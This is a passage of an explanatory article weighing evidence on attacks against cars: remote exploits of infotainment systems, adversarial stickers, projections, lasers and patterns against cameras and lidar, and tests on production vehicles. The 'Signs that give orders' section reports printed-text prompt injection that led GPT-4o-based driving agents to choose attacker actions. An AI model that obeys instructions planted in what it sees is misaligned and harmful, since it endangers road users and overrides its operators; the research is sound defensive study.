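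Sprint made the first repair within days by blocking the port on its network, and owners did not have to do anything. The second repair, a software update delivered on a USB stick or through a dealer, took much longer. According to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016), the company had repaired 1,134,759 of 1,416,709 vehicles by July 2016, or 80% after a year.

FCA US said that cars without the update were still at risk only from an attacker within about 30 metres, and only if the owner was among the roughly 3% who paid for a Wi-Fi hotspot. Miller and Valasek thought an attacker could also use a femtocell, a small private base station for mobile phones. This would also work only at close range, but the owner would not need a hotspot.

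### PerfektBlue and Volkswagen's four conditions

The Jeep attack showed that an attacker doesn't need a cable to the car. Debate then turned to how close the attacker must be, what the driver must do, and whether the attacker can reach the brakes through the infotainment system. All three questions came up in July 2025, when the Hungarian company PCA Cyber Security published four flaws under the name PerfektBlue. The flaws were in BlueSDK, Bluetooth software that the supplier OpenSynergy sells to carmakers. Used together, they let an attacker run programs on a car's infotainment system.

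PCA tested the attack on infotainment units from Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda, with software from 2020 to 2023, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers identify critical vulnerabilities in automotive Bluetooth systems*. The company described the flaws as critical and said that they affected millions of devices. That figure refers to devices that contain the software, but an attacker with a laptop can reach only those within Bluetooth range. PCA also said that the attack needed "at most 1-click from a user", according to SecurityWeek.

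Volkswagen's statement, in The Hacker News' *PerfektBlue Bluetooth Vulnerabilities* (2025), lists four conditions that must all hold at the same time:

- The attacker is no more than 5 to 7 metres from the car.
- The ignition is on.
- The user has put the infotainment system into pairing mode.
- The user approves the attacker's device on the screen.

Volkswagen's account is consistent with PCA's. The researchers' single click is the approval in Volkswagen's last condition, and PCA had itself said that pairing differs between carmakers. The two accounts leave opposite impressions because PCA gave the number of clicks, while Volkswagen listed everything that must be true before the click.

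Three of the four conditions tend to occur together. Someone connecting a new phone normally has the ignition on and the system in pairing mode, and expects a request to approve. The attacker has to be nearby at that moment and hope that the user does not compare the numbers on the two screens. Such moments are rare in a private car, since most owners pair a phone once, but they would be more frequent in a rental car.

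Of Volkswagen's conditions, the distance limit is the easiest for an attacker to get around. heise online's *PerfektBlue* and the 2011 study both note that an attacker can extend Bluetooth's range. Volkswagen also assumes that the attacker uses their own device. The 2011 team avoided having to pair a device by putting malware on a phone that the car already trusted. The published accounts of PerfektBlue do not report a test of that method, so it remains only a possibility.

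Volkswagen's more important claim was that the attacker could not get beyond the infotainment system. It said that steering, driver assistance, engine and brakes were on a different control unit with its own security functions. heise called this part of the statement "at least questionable", because many known attacks on cars had started in the infotainment system and moved on from there. But heise also thought that the conditions for a successful attack were quite unlikely to arise and that the discoverers had exaggerated the danger.

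heise's doubt rests on other cars, which is a reason to ask Volkswagen for evidence but does not show that its isolation fails. Volkswagen's statement does not mention any test of the isolation. PCA did not claim to have reached the steering or brakes of these cars either, and said that going further would depend on the car's design and might take additional flaws. The way to find out would be to start from a compromised infotainment unit in a complete Volkswagen and try to get a command through to the brakes.

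Whatever its size, the risk lasted longer than it needed to. OpenSynergy's *PerfektBlue* confirms that PCA reported the flaws in May 2024 and that the supplier sent corrections to its customers that September. According to CyberScoop, some carmakers still did not have them in June 2025. A carmaker that has a correction must then install it in its cars, and Volkswagen said some of its cars would have to be taken to a workshop.

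### A Nissan Leaf that turned its wheel

PCA had already carried out that kind of test on another make. In April 2025 its researchers showed how they had hacked into a 2020 Nissan Leaf over Bluetooth and reached its steering. They could turn the wheel remotely, even while the car was moving, according to SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025). They could also operate the doors, wipers, mirrors, windows and lights, record conversations and track the car. Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025) reports that they did not gain control of the accelerator or the brakes.

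SecurityWeek does not give the speed at which the steering worked. This matters because the researchers could control the Jeep's steering only at very low speed.

The attack on the Nissan Leaf gained access in a similar way to PerfektBlue, but under slightly easier conditions. In *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf*, Evdokimov and Motspan (2025) report that the car accepted pairing requests only while a particular Bluetooth menu was open, but then completed the pairing without asking the user. They suggest that radio interference might prompt a driver to open that menu.

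The Leaf had more internal barriers than the Jeep. Its infotainment system could normally send only messages from an approved list. The chip that passed those messages to the CAN bus checked the signature on new software, so the researchers could not replace its program as Miller and Valasek had done on the Jeep. A gateway also filtered traffic between the networks. The researchers still reached the steering, but they needed a further flaw in the chip to do it. TechSpot's *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely* also lists poor filtering between the CAN buses among the weaknesses they reported.

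This shows that a car can have a gateway and signed software and still let commands through from the infotainment system, so a carmaker who mentions such features has not shown that they work. It does not prove that the same attack would work in a Volkswagen.

The Leaf attack also doesn't fit a single level of access. The attackers had to be close to the car to get in, but then kept a connection over the mobile network and could send commands from anywhere. Volkswagen had said that a PerfektBlue attacker would have to stay within 5 to 7 metres of the car to use its audio functions, but that is true only if the attacker's program cannot use the car's own internet connection.

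TechSpot argued that the Leaf attack was not very serious because the work concerned one model, Nissan had heard about the flaws before the public did, and remote control is of little use to an attacker who cannot see the car. The last argument is weak on safety grounds, since TechSpot itself acknowledges that an attacker could cause random harm, and an attacker in a following car could see the target. Early warning helps only if the company acts on it. PCA began reporting the flaws in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed them in January 2024. In 2025 the company told SecurityWeek that it would not disclose specific countermeasures, so owners cannot tell from its reply whether their cars are safe.

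### Tesla's contest results and the tyre sensors

Some of the best evidence about breaking into a car's systems comes from Pwn2Own, a series of hacking contests that pay for working attacks on current products. Competitors at one recent Pwn2Own Automotive earned $886,000 for attacks on infotainment systems and electric car chargers, SecurityWeek reported in April 2025. These payouts show that skilled people keep finding ways in, but not that they can reach the brakes.

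The French security company Synacktiv has repeatedly entered hacking contests with attacks on Teslas. *0-click RCE on Tesla Model 3 through TPMS Sensors* (Berard, Imbert and Dehors, 2024) lists four wireless routes the company used: Wi-Fi in 2022, Bluetooth in 2023, and the mobile network and tyre-pressure sensors in 2024. The 2023 attack also took over the car's security gateway.

The mobile-network attack required no action by the driver. Berard and Dehors, in *0-Click RCE on the Tesla Infotainment Through Cellular Network*, say that it let them send "legitimate" CAN messages that had physical effects, such as opening the doors or boot. The wording suggests that they could send only what the infotainment system is normally allowed to send. If so, the internal barriers were still working, and an attacker who wanted to control the brakes would have needed more. The abstract does not give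 the distance from which the attack works, and the femtocell in the Jeep case shows that an attack on a mobile connection need not work nationwide.

The tyre-sensor attack returned to the news on 25 October 2026, when Antipov (2026) described it in *Кто-то ещё управляет вашей Tesla* ("Someone else is controlling your Tesla"), but Synacktiv had already won $200,000 and a Model 3 with it in March 2024. The original advisory, Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 VCSEC Integer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), states that Tesla learned of the flaw on 28 March 2024 and fixed it in software version 2024.14. Cars running that version or a later one are not vulnerable to this attack.

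Antipov's article describes limits on the attack that its headline leaves out. The attacker had to impersonate a new tyre sensor while the car was looking for a replacement, which it did only after more than 90 seconds of driving at 25 km/h or faster. A car covers at least 625 metres in that time, so a roadside transmitter would soon be out of range. Antipov considers it more realistic for an attacker to hide a device or stay close to the car during the drive. Hiding a device on the car would come close to requiring physical access, since somebody would have to walk up to the car and attach it.

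A successful attack gave the attacker control of the unit that manages entry to the car and permission to start it. From there the attacker could send arbitrary CAN messages. Antipov notes that the published material does not demonstrate opening the doors or starting the engine, and showing that the attacker could steer would take still more evidence. In 2019, Keen found that Tesla's power steering was hard to manipulate with added messages alone. A thief might need much less than control of the steering, and The Hacker News describes thieves who already unlock cars by plugging devices into exposed CAN wiring.

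### Through the manufacturer's servers

An attacker can also break into the carmaker's systems, without having to defeat the car's own defences. This requires a flaw in the online service, or the login of an owner or employee. An owner's login would normally open only that owner's car, while a flaw in the service could expose every car that uses it. SecurityWeek has reported such a flaw in Subaru's Starlink service, which exposed cars to remote hacking.

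An attacker at this level is limited mainly to the commands that the service offers. Checkoway and colleagues noted in 2011 that services such as General Motors' OnStar could already locate a stolen car and disable it. An intruder who took over such a service could presumably do the same to cars that had not been stolen. That could strand a great many people at once, but it is far less control than steering a car at speed, which an owner's app or a call centre has no need to do.

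Software updates are the exception, because they can change what the control units do. If a car checks signatures properly, an attacker who breaks into the update server also needs the manufacturer's signing key or a way to make the company's own systems sign a malicious update. The car would then install it as an ordinary update, so the attacker would have little need to defeat a gateway.

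## Fooling cameras and lidar on a real road

An attacker can show a car a false scene without breaking into anything, so condition A is usually easy to meet. Most of the difficulty is in meeting condition F, which requires that the false input still works under real conditions. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether this was possible.

### What a road does to an adversarial image

The basic method for making an adversarial example adjusts the individual pixels of one image file. On a road the attacker controls only the object, and the camera sees it at a size that keeps changing. Take a stop sign 0.75 metres wide and a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a round figure chosen for the example. The sign's width in the image is:

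width in pixels = 1,000 × 0.75 / distance in metres

A sign 75 centimetres wide spans 15 pixels of the camera image at 50 metres and 75 pixels at 10 metres. At 50 metres each pixel covers 5 centimetres of the sign, so any finer pattern blurs away. A car at 50 km/h closes that 40-metre gap in 2.9 seconds. A camera taking 30 images a second records about 86 in that time, each showing the sign at a slightly different size and angle.

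The images taken before the car has to brake matter much more than later ones. If the car brakes hard, at 8 m/s², it needs about 12 metres to stop. A sticker that hides the sign until the car is closer than 12 metres has worked, even if the software reads every later image correctly. If it hides the sign only over the last ten metres, it will probably change nothing, because the car is already braking.

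Other factors besides distance weaken an attack. Printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show, and sunlight or headlights change the colours again. Motion blurs fine detail. The camera's processor then adjusts the exposure, removes noise and compresses the image. In Keen's wiper test, for example, fine noise lost nearly all its effect when shown on a television screen.

### Expectation over transformation

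The standard remedy comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They called it expectation over transformation. Instead of fooling the model on one image, the attacker looks for a change that fools it on average over many simulated views. In the notation of the basic method, where f is the model, x the original image, δ the change, t the wrong label and L the distance from that label, the problem becomes:

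minimize E[L(f(r(x + δ)), t)], subject to E[‖r(x + δ) − r(x)‖] ≤ ε

The new symbol r stands for a random transformation, such as a change of distance, angle or brightness. The attacker draws r from R, a chosen range of conditions, and E is the average over those draws. The limit ε now applies to how different the object looks after the transformation, since that is what a person on the road would see.

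An invented example shows why averaging the loss over viewpoints favours robust patterns. Let L be −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. One sticker achieves p = 0.99 from half of all viewpoints and p = 0.01 from the other half, so its average loss is about 2.31. Another achieves p = 0.6 from every viewpoint, so its average loss is about 0.51. The method selects the second sticker because a p close to zero from any viewpoint adds a large loss to the average.

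The weak point is R, the attacker's guess about the conditions. If the simulated views leave out rain or low sun, there is little reason to expect the pattern to work in those conditions. Success on average also doesn't guarantee success on a particular stretch of road. A sticker could fool the model in 80% of frames but fail in the ones that determine whether the car brakes.

### The dispute of 2017

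In July 2017 Lu, Sibai and colleagues published *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. They had altered stop signs using the methods then available, printed them, and photographed them from different distances and angles. The neural network they tested recognized most of the signs correctly. They suggested that a moving car would misread such a sign only over a small range of distances. They asked whether anyone could build a pattern that worked from most viewpoints, and thought adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity if nobody could.

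Athalye replied within about a week in a post for OpenAI. The post showed a picture of a kitten, printed on an ordinary colour printer, that a classifier labelled a computer even as the camera zoomed and turned. A later paper with Engstrom and colleagues added a 3D-printed turtle. In photographs from various viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82% of the time and a turtle 2%.

This answered the question Lu and colleagues had asked, but the setup still differed from real driving. Nothing moved at traffic speed, and the software was a classifier, which only names what an image shows. A car needs a detector, which must also find the object in a crowded scene.

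Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues came closer with their stickered stop sign, in work first released later that month and published in 2018 as *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*. They filmed the sign from a car approaching from about 75 metres away at up to 20 mph (32 km/h). Their classifier labelled it a speed limit sign, as they intended, in 84.8% of the frames they checked. However, they cropped each frame to the sign before classifying it.

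In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu and colleagues objected to the cropping. They found that two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still recognized the stickered signs. They argued that cropping and resizing had removed most of the changes in scale and angle that make recognizing signs on the road difficult, and that there was no evidence of any physical pattern that could fool a detector.

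Two months later, three of the same four researchers described stop signs that did fool detectors, although they needed large changes, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues presented a hiding attack on YOLO in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. Outdoors, YOLO missed a stop sign covered by their printed poster in 72.5% of frames, and one with stickers in 63.5%. The same poster, designed for YOLO, hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of frames in the laboratory but only 40.2% outdoors.

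Lu and colleagues were wrong to suspect that changing viewpoints would defeat these attacks in general. They were right that success on a cropped image of a sign is weak evidence that an attack will fool a detector, and their criticism led to better experiments. But nobody on either side had tested a car that acted on what its software detected, so all of this evidence is about F rather than M.

### A strip of tape on a speed-limit sign

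Povolny and Trivedi, researchers at the security company McAfee, tested production cars. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how they lengthened the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign with a short strip of black tape. A 2016 Tesla with a Mobileye camera system read the sign as 85. When the driver switched on the cruise control function that adopts the posted limit, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph.

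The researchers did not need to know how Mobileye's model worked to fool it with tape. They began with stickers optimized against their own sign classifier, then simplified them until one strip was left. They found that a newer Mobileye camera did not make the mistake, and that Tesla's newer cars no longer used Mobileye's system. McAfee reported that neither company planned to fix the older system.

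Mobileye told MIT Technology Review that the altered sign could have fooled a human too. This is a reasonable point about the digits, and it would be easy to test by showing people the sign for half a second, but neither company offered such a test. Drivers also know what kind of road they are on. The 85 mph limit is the highest in the United States and applies only to one toll road in Texas, so a driver who glimpsed that number on a 35 mph street would probably assume they had misread it.

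Mobileye added that autonomous vehicles would supplement cameras with other data, such as crowdsourced maps. A map with speed limits would catch this error. That is a good argument about future cars, but it does not help the owner of a 2016 model, whose car accelerated. That owner's best defence was to notice and brake, which is a matter of N.

### Projected pedestrians

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) wanted an attack that leaves no trace, unlike tape on a sign, which can be found afterwards. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, they used a portable projector that cost about $300 to cast images onto roads and other surfaces at night. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot slowed from 18 to 14 mph (29 to 23 km/h) in response to a projected pedestrian. Projected road signs fooled a Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on unit that warns the driver but cannot steer or brake.

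Showing the pictures for an eighth of a second was enough to fool the Mobileye unit, and less than half a second was enough for the Tesla, so an attacker could hide a sign in a few frames of an advertisement on a roadside screen. The attacker would need control of the screen, which moves some of the difficulty back to A.

The projector needed darkness. It produced about 100 lumens, which gives 50 lux if the picture covers two square metres. Street lighting is often weaker than that, but daylight can reach several thousand lux even when the sky is overcast, and the picture would then be invisible.

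Mobileye told the researchers that it saw no flaw, because the system had recognized an image of a road sign as a road sign. That is defensible for a unit that only displays warnings, but it is a poor rule for a car that brakes by itself, since a real sign would not appear on a tree for only an eighth of a second. Nassi and colleagues showed that software can use clues such as an object's surface, depth, reflected light and surroundings by building a filter that checks them.

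Tesla declined to comment on the behaviour of a car whose internal configuration someone had modified. The researchers had enabled an unreleased stop-sign function for one experiment, but they said they had not altered the functions that made the car brake for a phantom, so Tesla's objection applies to only part of the work. A stronger objection would have been that slowing by 4 mph rarely hurts anyone. The slowdown still shows that F and M can go wrong in a production car.

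### Lidar, old and new

A picture on the road should not fool lidar, which measures distance with its own laser pulses. If an echo arrives after a time Δt, the distance is:

d = c × Δt / 2

Lidar calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return. An attacker can fire a laser at the sensor so that a false echo arrives at a chosen moment, which adds a point where nothing exists. The timing has to be precise, because an error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres.

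Much of the early work on lidar spoofing used one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16, which fires on a predictable schedule. For *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024) tested nine lidars. Using better equipment, they could add more than 6,000 points in a chosen pattern to the VLP-16's scan, compared with about 200 in earlier studies.

Many newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses at random. If the attacker's guess is off by a microsecond, the false point lands 150 metres from where it should be, so creating a convincing fake car is very hard. But the team found an attack that hides real objects and does not depend on timing. It floods the sensor with pulses, which replace the object's echoes with randomly scattered points. Some sensors also give their pulses a pattern and ignore echoes without it, which blocked much of the flood.

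The older experiments therefore overstated the danger of fake objects for cars with newer sensors, and did not show that hiding real objects might be easier. Anyone who cites a lidar attack as evidence about a particular car needs to know which sensor the car has.

These were measurements of sensors and detection models, not of moving cars. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) took up that objection in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*. They built a system that tracks an approaching vehicle and keeps the laser aimed at its lidar. They attacked from up to 110 metres away, with the vehicle travelling at 60 km/h, and report that the hiding attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres from the object. To stop from 60 km/h in 20 metres, a car must brake at:

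16.7² / (2 × 20) ≈ 6.9 m/s²

A car that first detects the object at this point must brake almost as hard as in an emergency stop on a dry road, so it has almost no margin. A version of the attack also worked on sensors that mark their pulses, if the attacker knew the scan timing. The team also attacked a vehicle controlled by widely used driving software, which is unusually strong evidence for this field. However, it was a research vehicle, not a commercial robotaxi, and the attack needs specialized equipment and considerable skill.

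Robotaxis usually combine lidar with cameras, so the software may reject a false object that only one sensor detects. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) confirms that the software can filter out the false lidar points in simple attacks, because they match nothing in the camera image. The study also found that an attacker can get round this defence by putting the false points in line with a real object. The camera then detects something in the same direction, and the two sensors appear to agree.

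An attacker can also fool lidar without a laser. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to hide objects from a lidar or make it detect objects that were not there. Varying or marking the sensor's pulses should not help, because the mirror reflects those same pulses. But someone has to place the mirror at the right angle on or near a road, where drivers may notice it.

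### Three optical attacks from 2026

Attacks published in 2026 target an earlier step, the way sensors form an image or calculate depth. An attacker who corrupts the image does not need to know which model will process it.

In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) exploited high dynamic range, which lets a camera capture bright and dark areas in the same image. Many cameras do this by merging short and long exposures taken in quick succession. The method assumes that the light stays constant between exposures. A rapidly pulsing lamp brightens some exposures more than others, and the merged image can even come out darker than it would have without the lamp.

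The team tried this on a parked car with a comma 3X, an add-on device that runs the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot. A 2-watt flashlight stood three metres directly in front of the camera, at a height of 1.5 metres. In 23.0% of the frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness. The areas around a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign instead became brighter and showed glare.

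OpenPilot's display normally showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object was in the way, but during the attack it showed neither. The software might have lost track of the road, but Domeke and colleagues do not claim this because they could not observe its internal decisions. They state that the experiment does not establish a failure of detection, planning or control.

Distance and angle severely limit the attack. In the team's simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.72 seconds. At 4 metres, a 20-watt source reduced the image's quality score by 80.2% at night but changed it by only 3.5% in daylight. The lamp also has to point almost straight at the camera, so on a road it would have to be in the lane or on the vehicle ahead. A test with a moving vehicle would show whether the effect lasts long enough to matter.

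The effect also varies by camera. Half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro, one of seven other cameras, were at least 80% darker than its images under steady light. Two cameras mostly produced brighter images. One camera that was not using high dynamic range also had severe darkening in more than a quarter of frames, so the merging of exposures may not explain all of the darkening.

A plausible defence is to discard an exposure that does not fit the others. In simulated night scenes, this caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and cut the typical brightness error from 60.5% to 12.6%. But the test corrupted only the longest of three exposures, and the unoptimized prototype added 109 milliseconds per image, which is too slow for a camera that delivers 30 images a second.

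Tape on a sensor moves with the car, so the attacker doesn't have to deal with distance or aim. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes "Perspective-Shift Attacks", which researchers from Munich presented in August 2026. The attacker has to touch the car to stick a particular kind of tape over a lidar or a camera. Laskov points out that these sensors are easy to reach from outside and that owners rarely check them.

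Elektronikpraxis' *Autonome Fahrzeuge gegen Cyberangriffe schützen* (2026) reports on research at the Technical University of Munich and warns that an inconspicuous film on the sensors can cause serious accidents. A film can spoil a measurement, but an accident also depends on M and N. The attacker must visit each target vehicle, as with a device plugged into the diagnostic port, and a robotaxi company that cleans its sensors regularly has a fair chance of finding the film.

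Striped patterns against stereo cameras are harder to dismiss. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and finds the distance of an object from how far its position differs between the two images:

Z = F × B / s

A stereo camera's distance from an object equals its focal length in pixels times the gap between its lenses, divided by the object's shift in pixels between the two images. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.12 metres, a car 12 metres ahead has a shift of 10 pixels. If the car's rear carries stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and find a shift of 14 or 6 pixels. The car then seems to be 8.6 or 20 metres away.

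Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can control such errors with simple repeating patterns. They traced the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, and found a similar weakness in three deep-learning models. With a commercial camera, the ZED2, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. They also showed the attack at up to 40 km/h, but only in the CARLA driving simulator.

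In the driving test, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The test used a real vehicle at the university's closed test site. The result is evidence about both M and F, but for a research system, not a carmaker's product.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, also said that the same error can happen naturally, for example with the regular bars of a fence. So a manufacturer that uses stereo cameras has a reason to test for the fault even if it expects no attacks. The team proposed changing the depth software to recognize repeating patterns and suppress the wrong match.

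### Signs that give orders

Some experimental driving systems decide what the vehicle should do using a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text. Such a model can process text in images, so an attacker can try writing an instruction on a sign. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the wording and colours that work best. The attacker does not need to know the model's internal workings, but must be able to query it and know the standing instructions its operator gives it.

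The search matters because crude signs often fail. In one scene with pedestrians on a crossing, the driving agent DriveLM correctly decided to stop despite a sign that read "Proceed", but decided to drive on when the same word appeared in slightly different colours. Over the whole experiment, wording had more influence than colour.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model, the signs made DriveLM choose the attacker's action in 81.8% of trials. The test used photographs of real streets with the sign added digitally, so no car drove, even in a simulator, although the paper's introduction lists this among its simulation results. On photographs that the search had not used, the rate was 81.9%, compared with 2.1% with no sign. The open model InternVL chose the attacker's action in 51.3% of those trials, but it also did so in 33.1% with no sign, so much of its apparent vulnerability was ordinary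 unreliability.

The team then printed the signs and tested them on a small robotic vehicle with another robot in its way. GPT-4o output the command to go ahead in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the obstacle and 92.5% when the sign was to one side, compared with 4.3% without a sign. The rates for InternVL were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4% without a sign. One GPT-4o answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then described the sign as an indication that it was safe.

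According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the vehicle drove itself through the halls of a university building. However, the percentages are based on the commands that the models gave for photographs from its camera, not on collisions. They show that printed text can still mislead the models when photographed through a real lens in poor indoor lighting.

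The 81.8% and 87.8% figures come from tests of general-purpose models, not production cars. The models had not been trained specifically for driving, and they chose an action from still images. A production car might also have radar, lidar or separate emergency braking that could overrule a command to drive into an obstacle. Burbano and colleagues justify using off-the-shelf models by saying that commercial autonomous vehicles allow them, but they cite PX4, autopilot software best known for its use in drones. They leave models tuned for driving to future work.

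Carmakers can't just tell their models to ignore text, because a driverless car has to understand temporary signs and people who direct traffic by hand. The car also has no way to check who wrote a sign. Burbano and colleagues argue that it should instead judge whether an instruction makes sense in the situation. The same kind of check would have caught an 85 mph limit on a 35 mph street.

Of the attacks in this table, only McAfee's tape and the projected phantoms changed how a moving production car drove. Stickers that are not in the table also did this in 2019, when they led Autopilot into the oncoming lane.

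| Attack | Conditions of the test | Result | Production vehicle tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign (Eykholt and colleagues) | Filmed from a car at up to 32 km/h, from about 75 m; sign cropped out of each frame | Intended wrong label in 84.8% of frames | No, a classifier processed the film |
| Tape on a speed-limit sign (McAfee) | Real sign; driver switched on cruise control | 35 read as 85; car began to accelerate | Yes, a 2016 Tesla |
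| Projected pedestrian (Nassi and colleagues) | Night; portable projector; 29 km/h | Car slowed to 23 km/h | Yes, a Tesla Model X |
| Laser against lidar (Sato and colleagues, 2024) | Nine sensors, older and newer | Fake objects on older sensors; hiding attack on many newer ones | No, sensors and detection models |
| Laser against lidar (Sato and colleagues, 2025) | 60 km/h; attack from up to 110 m | Object hidden at least 96% of the time, until 20 m away | No, a research vehicle |
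| Pulsed light (Domeke and colleagues) | 2 W flashlight, 3 m in front of the camera; car parked | Cone area severely darkened in 23.0% of frames | Only an add-on device in a parked car |
| Tape on a sensor (Laskov) | Attacker must touch the car | Lidar or camera misled | None named |
| Repeating pattern against stereo depth (Bhupathiraju and colleagues) | Closed test site; 40 km/h in simulation only | Half a second triggered emergency braking | No, a vehicle with a research driving system |
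| Printed command, DriveLM (Burbano and colleagues) | Street photographs; sign added digitally | Attacker's action in 81.8% of trials with GPT-4o | No |
| Printed command, small robot (Burbano and colleagues) | Indoors; real printed signs; varied lighting | Command to go ahead in 87.8% to 92.5% of cases with GPT-4o | No |

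## Tests on commercial cars and complete driving systems

Condition M in the chain is that an attack that works on a model also works on a car. The most direct way to test this is to try the attack on a car, but testing one car is not enough. McAfee's tape attack worked on a 2016 Tesla, which is little evidence about whether it would work on a Toyota built in 2023.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried the same published attacks on four recent cars.

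### Four cars on a rooftop

The researchers borrowed or rented the cars, all from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They named five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but tested only four, which they call C1 to C4, so that readers cannot match a result to a manufacturer. Each car reads road signs with a camera behind the windshield and shows them to the driver. C1 recognizes stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize speed-limit signs, and C2 recognizes both, which gives five combinations of car and sign.

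All the attacks were hiding attacks, meant to keep the sign off the display. The team chose three that their inventors had shown could transfer from one model to another in the physical world: the stop-sign stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, and attacks published by Zhao and colleagues in 2019 and by Jia and colleagues in 2022. None of the inventors had released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks with the inventors' advice. On the models the inventors had used, the rebuilt stickers succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% in the original paper. The rebuilt version of Jia's attack succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 98.8% originally, and that of Zhao's attack 84.5%, compared with 60.5%. Poor copying is therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

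Carmakers do not publish their models, so these had to be black-box transfer attacks. The team designed each one on two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks on two models gave six printed versions of each sign, and with five combinations of car and sign, that made 30 tests. The researchers ran each test three times on the roof of a parking structure, in afternoon sun. They started about 50 metres from the sign and drove at 5 mph (8 km/h), the highest speed allowed there.

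An attack succeeded if the display did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car passed a stop sign and as it passed a speed limit sign. With untouched signs, every car displayed the sign in every run.

| Car and sign | Did the car remember the sign? | Attack versions that hid it |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, 25 mph sign | Yes | 0 of 6 |
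| C3, 25 mph sign | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, 25 mph sign | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Eykholt's stickers, designed against Faster R-CNN, and Zhao's attack, designed against YOLO v5, each hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. In the other 28 tests, the attacks failed in every run. The overall success rate was 2 out of 30, or 6.67%, while the transfer rates in the original papers average 51.6%.

The two percentages measure slightly different things. The older figures come from academic models and mostly describe the share of camera frames in which the attack worked. The newer one is the share of tests in which a car drove up to a sign without displaying it. An attack that works in half the frames could easily score zero on the second measure.

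The published rates were also poor predictors of which attack would work. Eykholt's stickers fooled C2 despite having the lowest rate, 18.9%, while Jia's attack, which had the highest, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars. Its inventors had reported success on an unnamed commercial car.

Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every sale by all five named brands, including the one the team did not test, and assumes that each brand uses the same system in all its models. Leaving out the untested brand reduces the share to between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. Even so, no earlier test of these attacks had covered more than one car model.

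### Why one clear look at a sign can be enough

To find out why so many attacks had failed, the team parked each car in front of an untouched sign. They showed the sign for 1 or 3 seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past its location. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory. For example, a speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the empty spot. C1 had lost the stop sign from memory every time.

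The researchers call this behaviour spatial memorization. Once the car detects a sign, it keeps the sign and its position in memory until it has driven past, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking keeps a lost object for about 3 seconds at most. The design makes sense for speed limits, because a new limit applies only from the sign onwards and the car has to store it until then.

This is a serious obstacle for a hiding attack. If the pattern fails for a moment at 30 metres, the car memorizes the sign, and hiding it at 20 metres no longer helps. An appearing attack benefits from the same design, because the car needs to detect the false sign only once.

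Simple formulas show how large the effect can be. Let d be the distance from which the car can detect an untouched sign, v its speed, and t the shortest look that is enough for it to memorize the sign. The car covers a distance of v × t during one such look, so the approach contains this many segments:

m = d / (v × t)

Each segment is a chance to memorize the sign. Suppose that the attack works in any one segment with probability x, and that the segments are independent. A hiding attack has to work in all m of them:

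hiding success = x × x × … × x = x^m

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment, which has probability (1 − x)^m. So:

appearing success = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With five segments and x = 0.8, a hiding attack succeeds in 33% of approaches and an appearing attack in 99.97%. With x = 0.5, the figures are 3% and 97%. The average success rate over all frames would be the same for both attacks, 80% when x = 0.8 and 50% when x = 0.5. An attacker would need x to be about 0.98 to hide a sign from such a car in nine out of ten approaches.

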